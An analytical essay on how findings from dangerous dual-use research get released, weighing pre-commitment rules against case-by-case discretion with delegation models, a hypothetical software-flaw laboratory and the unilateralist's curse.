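# Pre-commitment and discretion in publishing dangerous research

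## What is decided when dangerous research is released?

Dual-use research is research whose results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A study of how a virus spreads may guide the design of a vaccine or a weapon, and a technique for finding software flaws is as useful for exploiting them as for fixing them. Releasing such work can help people cause serious harm, so somebody has to decide what to release, to whom and when. One approach is pre-commitment, which means fixing the decision, or the rule for making it, before anyone knows the result, in a way that is hard to undo. The other is discretion, which means deciding each release on its merits once the result is in hand. Software engineers, biologists and AI companies have tried both.

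According to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), American policy on "dual use" traditionally dealt with results that had both civilian and military applications, with nuclear physics as the classic case. In 2004 a National Research Council committee under Gerald Fink applied the term to technologies that can be used for either human benefit or bioterrorism. Read literally, that covers almost all of biology, so a federal advisory board defined a much smaller class, dual-use research of concern. The US government's 2024 definition, given in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025), essentially covers life-science work reasonably expected to yield something others could misapply, with little or no modification, to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national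 security.

An information hazard is a related but different concept. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined it as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The definition excludes false information, however much damage it does. It also excludes laboratory accidents. A pathogen escaping from a freezer is a danger of dual-use research, but the escape doesn't depend on anyone learning anything from the research.

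Bostrom's subdivisions matter for release because a precaution against one hazard can leave another in place. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as a genetic sequence or a blueprint. An idea hazard needs no specifics, since knowing that something is possible may be enough to guide a competent team. An attention hazard can arise when someone points out which already published facts are the potent ones. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, added the product hazard, which is finished software that a person with almost no skill can run. Deleting the data from a paper does not remove the idea hazard, and a prominent public warning may make the attention hazard worse.

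### Between full publication and silence

Ovadya and Whittlestone divided the release decision into what to release, when, and to whom, and listed options for each, whereas public argument tends to treat release as a yes-or-no choice.

The lightest restriction is redaction, which means publishing the research without the part that would most help an attacker. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how AI search tools come to cite public posts, includes the measurements but omits the templates for generating such posts. In 2013, researchers at California's health department announced a new strain of the bacterium that makes botulinum toxin but withheld its genetic data because there was no known antidote. According to the National Academies, existing antitoxins were later found to block the toxin.

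Another option is to delay publication. The holder of a finding can set a date, reassess every couple of months, or wait for an outside event, such as another group publishing the same thing. Staged release means releasing a result or model in steps, with time between them to watch for harm. Managed access means sharing sensitive material only with vetted people, under conditions, instead of publishing it. Staged release and managed access are often combined. For example, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI's plan to release its Astra model broadly while initially limiting its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

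One project can also use several of these at once. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) leaves out some operational details, and the team kept the worm's code private. Its university is setting up a process for qualified researchers to apply to use the material for defence. The team also informed the Canadian government and plans to release its test environment publicly.

Developers can also announce a result without its method. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly disclosed that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described two other cryptographic attacks in detail. Neither of those attacks affected any system in use,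 which probably explains most of the difference in disclosure.

Outsiders can't check a result that is announced without supporting details. Google tried to get around this in March 2026, when its researchers found that a future quantum computer could break the cryptography behind most cryptocurrencies with about a twentieth of the hardware previously estimated. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, explain that Google withheld the design and published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets readers verify that Google has a design with the stated properties without seeing it. The technical paper, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), concedes that estimates without supporting data "can appear unscientific". Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*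 (2026) describes how the security firm forged a proof with better figures than Google's. Google fixed the software and its scientific claims stood, but the forgery showed that readers had to trust the proof software as well as the physicists.

The most restrictive options are to publish nothing or, more drastically, not to do the research. The scheme that Atanda and colleagues drew up for the policy institute RAND ranges from open release, through publication without methods or sensitive data, to sharing with a few people who need to know, to abandoning the research.

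### Four moments of choice

The choice can come before funding, when the result appears, at submission to a journal, or after release. RAND's scheme covers the first three. Researchers fill in a short form with their proposal, then a longer one within eight weeks of starting and no later than the project's midpoint. They repeat both at the end of the project, before publication, partly to catch hazards nobody foresaw.

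Early review causes little disruption, because nobody has yet spent years on the work and there is nothing to leak. But reviewers also have little information about how the research will be used. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) point out that much AI research aims at general capabilities, whose uses are hard to predict at the outset. By the time of submission, reviewers can read the finding, but much of it may already have spread through conference talks and conversations between colleagues. The Fink committee wanted review at the earliest stages for this reason. The National Academies add that careers depend on publications, so everyone involved at submission has a motive to let the paper through, which may be a stronger reason for early review.

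After release, the authors can still hold back the code, decline to promote the work, or cancel the next stage. Under managed access, they can also revoke someone's account, but that person keeps what they have learned.

### An invented laboratory

Suppose a laboratory of a dozen people has built a new method for finding flaws in industrial software, the kind that runs pumps, boilers and assembly lines. In its first trial, the method finds serious flaws in widely used products from several vendors. Each vendor can write a repair in a few months, but plants install repairs slowly because they have to stop the machinery to do it. The method would presumably also find flaws in products the laboratory hasn't tested.

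The laboratory has a list of flaws and a method for finding others. Vendors can repair the flaws, but no repair protects against the method itself. Some of the staff want to publish both, since other defenders could use them and a good paper would bring in money. Others want to tell the vendors and say nothing more.

The setting is fairly realistic. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) covers an open letter in which more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on targets including hospitals and water treatment plants.

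### How fixed, by whom, and how hard to change

People who argue about "rules" for publishing dangerous research are often arguing about different things. One is how fixed the rule is. The laboratory could adopt any of these for its list of flaws:

| Form | What the laboratory would adopt |
|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Publish each flaw ninety days after telling the vendor, repaired or not |
| Default with exceptions | Publish after ninety days unless the director gives written reasons for waiting |
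| General standard | Publish when the likely help to defenders exceeds the likely help to attackers |
| Case by case | Adopt no text, and hold a meeting when there is something to discuss |

A default is what happens to a finding unless someone makes the case for an exception, and it can be either release or secrecy. US policy since the Reagan years has favoured open release of research unless the government has classified it. The default for nuclear weapons design is secrecy because, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes, the Atomic Energy Act makes such information secret from the start.

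The decision about release may rest with the author, as with the study of AI search, or with an institution or the state. At RAND, the leadership decides on each project and can call in outside reviewers. This is a form of institutional review, meaning assessment by a body other than the authors. In the United States, the government can block publication of a patent application on security grounds. Usually more than one of these parties has a say. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) summarises the World Health Organization's framework, which spreads responsibility across scientists, institutions, funders, publishers and governments. When many people hold the same finding and any one of them can release it, the most optimistic tends to decide for all, a problem called the unilateralist's curse.

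Rules also differ in how hard they are to change. The laboratory's director could rewrite a policy on its website in an afternoon, but changing a contract with the vendors would require their consent, and changing a statute would require the legislature to act. An escape clause is part of the rule and lets people set it aside, without changing it, under stated conditions and with a stated penalty.

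How strict a rule is, how hard it is to drop, and who applies it can vary independently. A law that orders a board to weigh every manuscript on its merits is very hard to change, but it leaves the board complete discretion. A ninety-day rule that a laboratory posts on its website leaves no discretion while it stands, but the laboratory can drop it with almost no consequences. Pre-commitment needs both a rule that settles the case and serious consequences for dropping it. A biologist who objects to "rigid rules" may object only to the government applying them.

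Whittlestone and Ovadya distinguish between what the options are, when to use each, what the process is, who decides, and who manages and funds it all. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a four-level ladder of disclosure and, separately, a procedure for adjudicating hazards. Whittlestone and Ovadya's list omits how hard the rules should be to change, which is a large part of pre-commitment.

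### What nobody knows at the time

Whoever decides whether to publish dangerous research has poor information. The National Academies use an old distinction between risk, where one can calculate the odds, and uncertainty, where one can name the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. Publication decisions mostly involve uncertainty.

Ovadya and Whittlestone describe a path to misuse in which a malicious person must notice a capability, turn it into something usable, and then find it worth the continuing effort. Many findings stall at one of these steps. Face2Face, a technique for altering facial expressions in live video, had existed for three years when they wrote, and nobody had turned it into an easy product. The absence of misuse so far is therefore weak evidence of safety, because one convenient program may be enough to make a capability easy to misuse. Atanda and colleagues describe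 a case of real malicious intent, an al-Qaeda biological weapons programme that drew on articles in leading Western journals but never achieved its aim.

Under RAND's scheme, researchers score likelihood and consequence from one to five. RAND acknowledges that the scale is weak at the low end, where probabilities of 0.01 per cent and 1 per cent can receive the same score. For an event that would injure a million people, those probabilities correspond to 100 and 10,000 expected injuries.

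It is also hard to judge how much publication adds to what people already know. The AI search study defended its publication partly by arguing that firms already sell the manipulation it measured. That is a good argument when it's true, but two papers that are each harmless can be dangerous together, which Ovadya and Whittlestone call the composition problem. The value to defenders is just as hard to judge, because it depends on whether they can act on the information. Google justified withholding its design by saying that the affected systems are hard to fix. By the same reasoning, the laboratory has a better case for publishing its flaws after a delay than for publishing its method.

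Faced with these unknowns, researchers in the same field make different choices about what to release. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on AI agents built for hacking and found that the authors had released their code or prompts in 27 of them.

The unknown that people perhaps misjudge most is how soon others will find the same thing. Craig Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, recalls that he had intended to publish the improvement behind Google's result and met "pushback on the wisdom of publishing". Google announced the result on 31 March. By 2 June André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, had released *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026), with a design that needed slightly more qubits than Google's and about a tenth fewer operations. Ivezic (2026), in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking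 ECC Reproduced and Improved*, reports Gidney's explanation that the core technique was already visible in a paper the same team had published the previous October, and that the announcement drew attention to the problem and made clear that it had a solution. This closely fits Bostrom's description of an idea hazard. Gidney concluded, "We should just publish openly."

That claim is too broad to rest on one case. The work was mathematics, it needed no rare samples or special equipment, and half of what it drew on had already been published. A finding that depended on an unusual pathogen might stay exclusive for much longer. Google's 63 days are a more worrying precedent for the laboratory, because its method is software.

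### What can be undone

A laboratory that withholds a method can still publish it later, but it can't undo publication once others have copies. Ovadya and Whittlestone use the term "access ratchet" to describe how wider access to a technology generally can't be taken back. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) extends this concern to AI systems that produce new knowledge quickly, where dangerous information could spread too far to be recalled.

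Waiting therefore has a value of its own, provided that the wait teaches somebody something. The arithmetic is short. Suppose that publishing the method brings a benefit B and, with probability p, also does damage H, where H is larger than B. Suppose that a few months' wait would reveal whether the damage would occur, at a cost c in delayed benefit. And suppose that with probability q someone else publishes the method in the meantime, with the same consequences. Waiting then beats publishing at once when

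(1 − q) × p × (H − B) > c.

With B at 10, H at 100, p at 5 per cent and no rivals, the left side is 4.5, so a delay is worthwhile if the loss from waiting is less than that. With an 80 per cent chance that a rival publishes first, the figure drops to 0.9. Even this overstates the value of delay, since it assumes that waiting will settle the question, and often it won't.

Withholding is not fully reversible either. The laboratory can publish later, but it cannot undo an attack that shut down a plant in the meantime through a flaw its operators had never heard of. Secrecy also leaves power with whoever holds the secret, which is a standard objection to restricting access to AI. The case for waiting also differs between a flaw and the method. A flaw loses most of its danger once the plants have installed the repair, so a delay in publishing it has a natural end, while a delay in publishing the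 method does not.

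## Why would researchers bind their own later judgement?

A laboratory might commit early to what it will publish because other people will behave differently if they know what is coming, or because it expects its own judgement to get worse once it has something to publish. The commitment gives up the flexibility that can make waiting valuable. A laboratory that decides in January what it will publish in June can't use anything it learns in between.

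### When a good plan stops being the best choice

Economists used to defend fixed rules for governments mainly by saying that officials knew too little to improve on them. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) gave a reason for rules that applies even when a government knows what its policies will do and wants only what is best for its citizens.

"Rules Rather than Discretion" gives the example of a flood plain where the government would like nobody to build houses. Once houses are there, though, its best option is to protect them with costly dams and levees. Builders know this, so they build, and the government pays. If the government could convincingly promise never to build a dam, the plain would stay empty. But if people built there anyway, breaking the promise would become the better choice. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the plan that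 is best beforehand may not be the sensible one to follow when the time comes.

The mathematics needs only two periods. Let π₂ be the government's policy in period two, x₁ and x₂ what everyone else does in periods one and two, and S the resulting welfare. X₁ and X₂ describe how people's actions respond to policy and to what came before. Because people act on what they expect, π₂ affects x₁. Seen from the start, the best π₂ satisfies

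∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + (∂X₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)] = 0.

By period two, x₁ has already happened, so a government choosing afresh ignores the last term. The two choices agree only if later policy doesn't affect what people did earlier, or if what they did earlier doesn't affect welfare. Kydland and Prescott argue that a government can end up worse off even when it weighs the whole future correctly.

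The invented laboratory has this problem with its list of software flaws. Suppose a vendor can repair a flaw in 90 days if it hurries and in 180 if it doesn't. In arbitrary units, attackers do 2 units of harm if the repair arrives on day 90, 5 if it arrives on day 180, and 10 if the laboratory publishes the flaw unrepaired. If no repair is ready on day 90, waiting leads to less harm than publishing, so the laboratory will wait. A vendor that foresees this has no reason to hurry. With a binding promise to publish on day 90, the harm would be 2 if the vendor met the deadline and 10 if it missed. The promise reduces average harm if fewer than three in eight vendors would miss the deadline.

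This reasoning applies to biology even though viruses don't respond to expectations, because biologists adjust their work to what they expect journals to publish. If journals publish any finished study on the ground that the work is done and has some value, researchers will keep doing studies that the same editors would have preferred nobody to start.

Kydland and Prescott wanted rules that were hard to change except in emergencies, and simple enough that everyone could see when a policymaker broke them. They suggested that Congress pass monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years, which would stop anyone from rewriting a rule to suit the case at hand. A laboratory could copy this by applying any change in its publication policy only to projects that start afterwards.

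### What a result does to its author

A researcher's wishes may change once the result is known, unlike those of Kydland and Prescott's government, which wants the same thing throughout. Credit for a discovery goes largely to whoever publishes first, and before the experiment there is no credit to lose. A result can also lead to a job or a grant, but usually only if people can read it. Publishing can't bring back the years already spent, so they shouldn't affect the decision, but most people would find it hard to leave three years' work unpublished.

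Competition is harder to judge, because a rival close behind is also a legitimate reason not to wait. An author who says that another group will have the result by spring may be right or looking for an excuse, and outsiders, and perhaps even the author, can't easily tell which.

It is hard to measure how far such pressures distort judgements about danger, but there is a parallel in business. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a practitioner's account of corporate investment in which project sponsors play down risks, partly because larger projects may bring them better pay and promotion. Sponsors often know their projects better than head office does, just as an author usually knows a dangerous finding better than any reviewer.

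Here, an author's publication bias is the gap between how much the author wants to release and how much would be best for everyone. (The term usually refers to journals' preference for positive results.) The gap can open over time, as when a researcher who favoured caution in the first year of a project wants to publish everything in the third. It can also exist from the start, because the author gets the credit while strangers bear the harm. A researcher who fears a change of heart has a reason to ask for a binding rule, but one whose interests have always differed from the public's will probably accept it only if an employer, a funder or the state insists.

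### What the author knows

The case for discretion is that researchers learn things nobody knew when the rule was written. The laboratory's staff will find out how much skill their method takes, whether it works on products outside the trial, and how quickly vendors can respond.

If outsiders could check all this, the rule could refer to it. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) makes this point about saving, using a model of a person who will learn later how badly they need money but also expects to be tempted to spend too much. If others could verify the need, a contract could depend on it and remove the temptation. Because only the person knows, any limit strict enough to prevent overspending will sometimes prevent justified spending too. The same model applies to a government that likes public spending more than its citizens do, and to people who ignore how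 their choices affect their neighbours. A researcher whose papers put strangers at risk fits the model fairly well.

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) compares the two by the effort needed to determine what the law should require. Lawmakers set the content of a rule, such as a speed limit, before people act, whereas much of the content of a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, is decided only when someone applies it afterwards. Rules take more effort to write because lawmakers have to investigate in advance, but standards take more effort each time someone has to work out what they require. If a publication rule took 100 hours to draft and one hour per paper to apply, and a standard took ten hours to draft and five hours per paper to apply, the rule would take less time overall from the 23rd paper onwards.

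Software flaws are common and often resemble one another, so one detailed rule can cover many cases. New ways to make a pathogen more dangerous are rare, and a detailed rule for one may take effort to draft and never be used. If effort were the only consideration, rules would suit software flaws and standards would suit much of biology.

Kaplow also separates when a law gets its content from how detailed it is. A rule can set different terms for twenty kinds of finding, and a standard can be a single vague sentence, so rules need not be crude, though people often object that they are. A court normally applies a legal standard, but in a laboratory the author may apply it, which brings the bias back in.

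### A model of the trade-off

Economists have a simple model for weighing an expert's knowledge against the expert's bias. Release ranges from 0 (publishing nothing) to 1 (publishing everything). Every finding has a best level of release, t, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the author knows t. The author prefers t + b, up to a maximum of 1, where b is the publication bias. The loss is the squared distance between the actual release and t, so one large error adds more to the loss than several small ones with the same total.

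A fixed rule applies the same level to every finding. The best level is 0.5, which gives an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083.

Under free judgement, the author releases b too much whenever t is below 1 − b, which adds b² × (1 − b) to the average loss. When t is above 1 − b, the author publishes everything, and the excess shrinks from b to zero as t approaches 1, which adds b³/3. The total average loss is b² − (2/3)b³.

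An author who can choose freely up to a ceiling of 1 − b still releases b too much when t is below 1 − 2b, which contributes b² × (1 − 2b). The author releases all other findings at exactly 1 − b, which is too high for some and too low for others, by at most b, and this contributes (2/3)b³. The total is b² − (4/3)b³, for b up to 0.5.

| Author's bias, b | Fixed rule at 0.5 | Free judgement | Judgement under a ceiling of 1 − b |
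|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.035 | 0.029 |
| 0.35 | 0.083 | 0.094 | 0.065 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0.083 |

Free judgement beats the fixed rule until b reaches about 0.33, a third of the scale, so even a quite biased author can do better than a rule that ignores everything the author knows. The ceiling beats both until b reaches 0.5. At that point the ceiling is so low that the author always releases exactly 0.5, which makes it the same as the fixed rule.

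*Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) proves that no other binding arrangement, even one that uses lotteries, does better than the ceiling in this model. When the bias is above 0.5, the best arrangement is to ignore the author and impose 0.5. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) shows that, in a more general version of the model, a single permitted range is best when the two sides' preferences are close enough.

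Amador and colleagues explain that the limit should sit at the top because, at the extreme, the person wants more than any circumstances could justify, so accommodating the wish gains nothing. They also find that the limit should tighten as temptation grows. A simple limit is the whole solution only if the cases are suitably distributed. *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2013) corrected two of Amador and colleagues' results and showed that the best arrangement can include deliberate waste, a burden that helps nobody but makes the tempting option less attractive. A tedious application for permission to publish more could have that effect.

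Oddly, the ceiling restricts only the safer findings. When b is 0.2, the ceiling is 0.8, so it affects only findings with t above 0.6. An author with a very dangerous finding, whose best level is 0.1, still releases 0.3. A ceiling low enough to prevent this would also suppress a lot of harmless work, because only the author can tell which findings are dangerous.

Suppose outsiders can tell whether a finding belongs in the lower or upper half of the scale. A fixed rule for each half, at 0.25 and 0.75, loses about 0.021 on average. That is less than the single ceiling loses, and less than the 0.035 lost under free judgement at b = 0.2. A separate ceiling for each half reduces the loss to about 0.019. So a decent classification of hazards can be worth more than the author's private knowledge.

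The institution has to bind itself as well. When an author with a known bias of 0.2 chooses to release 0.5, the institution can work out that the best level is 0.3 and will want to cut the release to that level. But if authors expect the cut, they will ask for more, and their choices will stop being informative. This is Kydland and Prescott's problem again, with the institution in the government's position. Goltsman and colleagues compare binding arrangements with ones in which the decision-maker only takes advice, and point out that commitment can't make the decision-maker worse off.

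### Weak enforcement and unfamiliar cases

The model assumes that the author obeys the ceiling, but without a penalty for breaking it, the ceiling is only advice. Suppose an author with a bias of 0.2 accepts being held up to 0.1 below the preferred level but breaks the rule if the gap is larger. The author then ignores the ceiling whenever t exceeds 0.7. The average loss rises from 0.029 to 0.033, which removes more than two-thirds of the ceiling's advantage over free judgement.

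Whoever sets the ceiling also has to estimate the bias. If they assume 0.2 when the truth is 0.35, they set the ceiling at 0.8 rather than 0.65, which is too loose. The loss is then 0.072, compared with 0.094 under free judgement, so the ceiling keeps most of its advantage. If they assume 0.35 when the truth is 0.2, the ceiling is too tight and the loss is 0.035, no better than under free judgement.

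That conclusion assumes that releasing too much is as bad as releasing too little. Releasing too much is often worse, because nobody can take back a published method. Suppose that excessive release does four times as much harm as excessive secrecy of the same size. The best fixed rule then drops from 0.5 to a third, and free judgement does better than that rule only up to a bias of about 0.21. For an author with a bias of 0.2, the best ceiling falls from 0.8 to 0.6. Irreversible harm is therefore a reason for stricter limits, but a ceiling with some discretion under it still leads to a smaller loss than a fixed rule (0.096 against 0.148).

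A more basic problem is that the rule-writer may not know which cases will arise. The model assumes that harmless and dangerous findings are equally common, but in a new field nobody has the experience to know whether they are. He and colleagues drop this assumption and judge each arrangement by its largest possible loss. The fixed rule at 0.5 can lose 1/4, because every finding might belong at one end of the scale. Free judgement never loses more than b², so it is better until b reaches 0.5. When b is 0.35, the fixed rule has the smaller average loss, but its worst-case loss is 0.25, compared with about 0.12 for free judgement. The ceiling's worst-case loss is also b², so it offers no more protection than free judgement.

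To improve on that, He and colleagues need a lottery. Their best rule has a low default, a band of forbidden levels just above it, and a higher range within which the author may choose, with limits drawn at random. For a bias of 0.35, the default is about 0.32, the author can never choose anything between that and 0.38, and the worst possible loss falls from about 0.12 to 0.10. Because of the forbidden band, an author who wants slightly more than the default has to decide whether the finding justifies a much bigger step. The same rule remains best if the rule-writer knows only an upper limit on the author's bias. *Random Cap* (2026) studies a similar problem and also arrives at a lottery, but over the ceiling itself.

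A low default with a high hurdle seems like something a laboratory could adopt. Telling a researcher that her paper had failed a coin toss would be harder, but without the lottery the improvement in the worst case disappears. Worst-case reasoning is also very pessimistic, since it ignores how likely the worst case is. Still, He and colleagues do show that ignorance about future findings weakens the case for a fixed rule. Their model can't represent a kind of finding that nobody imagined, and a rule would need an escape clause for such findings.

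Authors may also have to work to learn t. Testing how easily someone could misuse a method takes time, and an author who expects unwelcome news may prefer not to look. Ball and Gao (2024) study an agent who must make an effort to become informed. They find that the rule should sometimes forbid middling decisions, because an uninformed agent would choose those. For a laboratory, this could mean not letting staff settle for publishing most of their work because they haven't investigated the risks.

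### Companies that prefer silence

All this assumes that authors lean towards publishing. A company may lean towards withholding, because it can lose customers by admitting a flaw in its product and lose an advantage by publishing a technique its rivals lack. In the model, such a company has a negative b. If b is −0.2, it wants to release 0.2 less than would be best for everyone, or nothing if the best amount is below 0.2.

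A ceiling doesn't reduce the loss from this bias. The company never wants to release more than 0.8, so a ceiling of 0.8 leaves the loss at 0.035, and a ceiling of 0.5 raises it to about 0.062. A floor does reduce the loss, because it requires the company to release a minimum amount whatever it would prefer. By symmetry, the best floor is 0.2, which lowers the loss to 0.029, exactly as a ceiling of 0.8 does for an author who is too keen to publish. *Prior-Free Delegation* (McGovern, Napp and Zheng, 2026) finds the same reversal when the rule-writer doesn't know how common the different cases are.

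Suppose one of the vendors buys the invented laboratory. The staff and findings stay the same, but the new owner would rather nobody heard about flaws in its pumps. A policy that only limits what the laboratory may publish would suit this owner. A floor on disclosure might require the laboratory to tell every plant that a flaw exists, which products have it, and how to reduce the danger until a repair is ready. Even a modest floor carries some risk, because announcing that a flaw exists is itself an idea hazard.

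Outsiders often can't tell whether a company leans towards publishing or withholding. One that withholds a method because it is dangerous may be right about the danger and also benefit from its rivals' ignorance, and outsiders can't tell from its silence which motive mattered. A company can also lean different ways on different findings, if it is eager to announce results that impress customers and reluctant to disclose those that worry them. McGovern and colleagues show that, under fairly restrictive conditions, a rule-writer who knows nothing about how several decisions are related does best to set a separate rule for each. Those conditions may not hold for a real company, but separate limits still seem sensible. One rule could set a minimum for what the laboratory's new owner tells plants about flaws, and another could set a maximum for what it publishes about the method for finding them.

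## What goes wrong when each holder of a finding decides alone?

In the unilateralist's curse, the most optimistic holder of a finding decides for all. This can happen even when every holder wants only what is best for everyone, and even when the holders don't lean towards release on average. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) compares it with an auction, where the bidder with the highest estimate of an object's worth wins and so tends to overpay.

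### One bad finding, five holders

Let V be the true value of releasing a finding, negative if release does more harm than good. Each of N holders forms an estimate equal to V plus a random error. The errors average zero and are independent of one another. Each holder publishes if their own estimate is above zero. If F(x) is the probability that an error is smaller than x, then for a harmful finding the chance that at least one holder publishes is

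1 − F(−V)^N.

Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single holder publishes only after overestimating by more than 1, which happens 16 per cent of the time. With five holders, the chance that at least one publishes is 58 per cent, and with ten it is 82 per cent. Whether the finding gets published depends on the highest estimate, which averages about +0.16 with five holders, even though the average estimate remains −1 however many holders there are.

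A mistake that any one scientist is unlikely to make can become likely when many scientists decide separately. Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asks whether the laboratory synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, was a case of the unilateralist's curse, and imagines one scientist in 100 pursuing work that should be left alone. If 100 scientists each had an independent 1 per cent chance of making that mistake, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them would make it.

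If the five holders vote instead, a majority releases the bad finding only 3 per cent of the time, because at least three of them must make the same large mistake. Requiring all five to agree would almost eliminate bad releases, but it would also block many good ones. When the true value is +1 and the finding should be released, at least one holder underestimates the value by more than 1, and so blocks the release, 58 per cent of the time.

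| Rule for five holders | Bad finding (−1) released | Good finding (+1) withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may release | 58% | 0.01% |
| One holder decides for all | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| All must agree | 0.01% | 58% |

A manuscript that needs the consent of its co-authors, a university, a funder and a journal is close to the last row. Requiring unanimity can still make sense when releasing a bad finding would do much more harm than withholding a good one. If good and bad findings were equally common and these error rates held, unanimity would beat a majority vote once the harm from release was about 18 times as great. A ratio that high seems plausible for a technique that could start a pandemic, but not for most software flaws.

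### Three ways to conform

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. People acting for the common good in this position should become less willing to act alone, enough that the unilateralist's curse would disappear if everyone did the same. They describe three ways to do this, which require quite different things of people.

One remedy is to share data and reasoning. If five holders averaged their estimates and acted on the result, they would release the bad finding only 1.3 per cent of the time. But they would first have to find one another, and Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas point out in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013) that they may not know of one another. Describing a dangerous finding to a stranger to ask for advice may also spread it. And people can still disagree after they have discussed everything.

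The second way requires no contact between holders. Each holder asks what release would be worth if their own estimate were the highest of all, and sets a stricter bar accordingly. In the 2016 paper's example, where true values vary around zero as much as the errors do, each of two holders should publish only if their own estimate exceeds 0.54, and each of four only if it exceeds 1. With a bar of 1, at least one of the four would release the bad finding 9 per cent of the time instead of 50 per cent. But holders have to guess how many others have the finding and how good their judgement is, and trust them to apply the same bar. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually manage this.

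Even perfect reasoners would make many mistakes if they decided alone. The post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* follows the reasoning of a holder who thinks a paper should be published. Her choice matters only if nobody else publishes, in which case the others presumably think the paper harmful, so she should stay silent. But if everyone reasons this way, she can learn nothing about the others' opinions from their silence, and she should trust her own. The solution is for each holder with a favourable impression to publish with a fixed probability, which is about 15 per cent if there are 15 holders who are each right 75 per cent of the time. A harmful paper would then appear 43 per cent of the time, and a good one would stay unpublished 18 per cent of the time. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2 per cent of the time, so understanding the curse helps, but much less than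 being able to talk.

The third way is for holders to defer to the group in action while keeping their own opinions. Almost any rule that picks one decider will do. Bostrom and colleagues use the example of letting the tallest holder decide, which would cut bad releases from 58 to 16 per cent. More realistically, holders can follow an existing law or institution, hold a vote, or imagine a vote and publish only if they think it would pass. Following an institution works only if it covers everyone, and a national law may leave the decision to the most permissive country. Holders must be in contact to hold a real vote. They can imagine one without contact, but they then have to guess what strangers think, and people often overestimate how far others agree with them.

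It is also unclear who should vote. Outsiders can't judge a secret finding without learning it, and telling them would already disclose it. The people able to publish may be unusually optimistic, because anyone who thought the work was a bad idea didn't do it. If the invented laboratory polled everyone who has a method for finding industrial software flaws, it would miss the firms that could have built one and chose not to.

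The curse is another reason for pre-commitment, because the holder with the highest estimate doesn't feel that it is the highest. It just seems correct to them. If holders agree on a stricter bar or a vote before they have results, none of them has to recognise later that they are the optimist.

### The case for defying the majority

Hornbein (2020), in *The unilateralist's "curse" is mostly good*, objects that much progress has come from people who defied those around them, such as the physician Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman. People already face strong pressure to conform, including loyalty to friends and the risk of losing funding, and Hornbein thinks a general principle of conformity would add to it. He argues that anyone who wants a finding withheld should point to its specific harms. Bostrom and colleagues had already conceded much of this history, and in their 2013 version they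 admitted that the principle seemed to require Galileo to obey the Church.

They have three replies. People may remember the defiant acts that succeeded and forget those that failed, such as Thomas Austin's release of European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Past scholars may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence, in which case it would do more harm now that science rewards originality. Or humanity may, in effect, have made one very large gamble on science and been lucky.

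A reader's comment on *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good* points out that the model covers only people who share a goal. Galileo and the Church did not, and perhaps neither did Daniel Ellsberg and the officials whose conduct he exposed by leaking the Pentagon Papers. Defying people who have other aims or something to hide is a different problem from overruling equally well-meaning colleagues.

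Hornbein is probably right about most science, where others can correct a mistaken publication. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gives the example of a researcher whose screening finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The researcher should pass it on despite the doubts, because years of trials are designed to catch this kind of error. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, where no later stage will catch the mistake. Hornbein makes an exception for weapons technology but says its dangers are widely understood and altruists are a minor factor there. That description fits the design of a known weapon better than a new finding, whose dangers only a few well-meaning researchers may have had the chance to consider.

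### When the holders share their mistakes

The figures so far assume independent errors. But members of one laboratory read the same test results and trust many of the same people. Suppose half the variance in each person's error comes from a source common to all five. They now tend to be right or wrong together, so the chance that at least one of them publishes the bad finding falls from 58 to 41 per cent, but the chance that a majority votes to release it rises from 3 to 11 per cent. If all five made identical errors, both chances would be 16 per cent, the same as for one person deciding alone.

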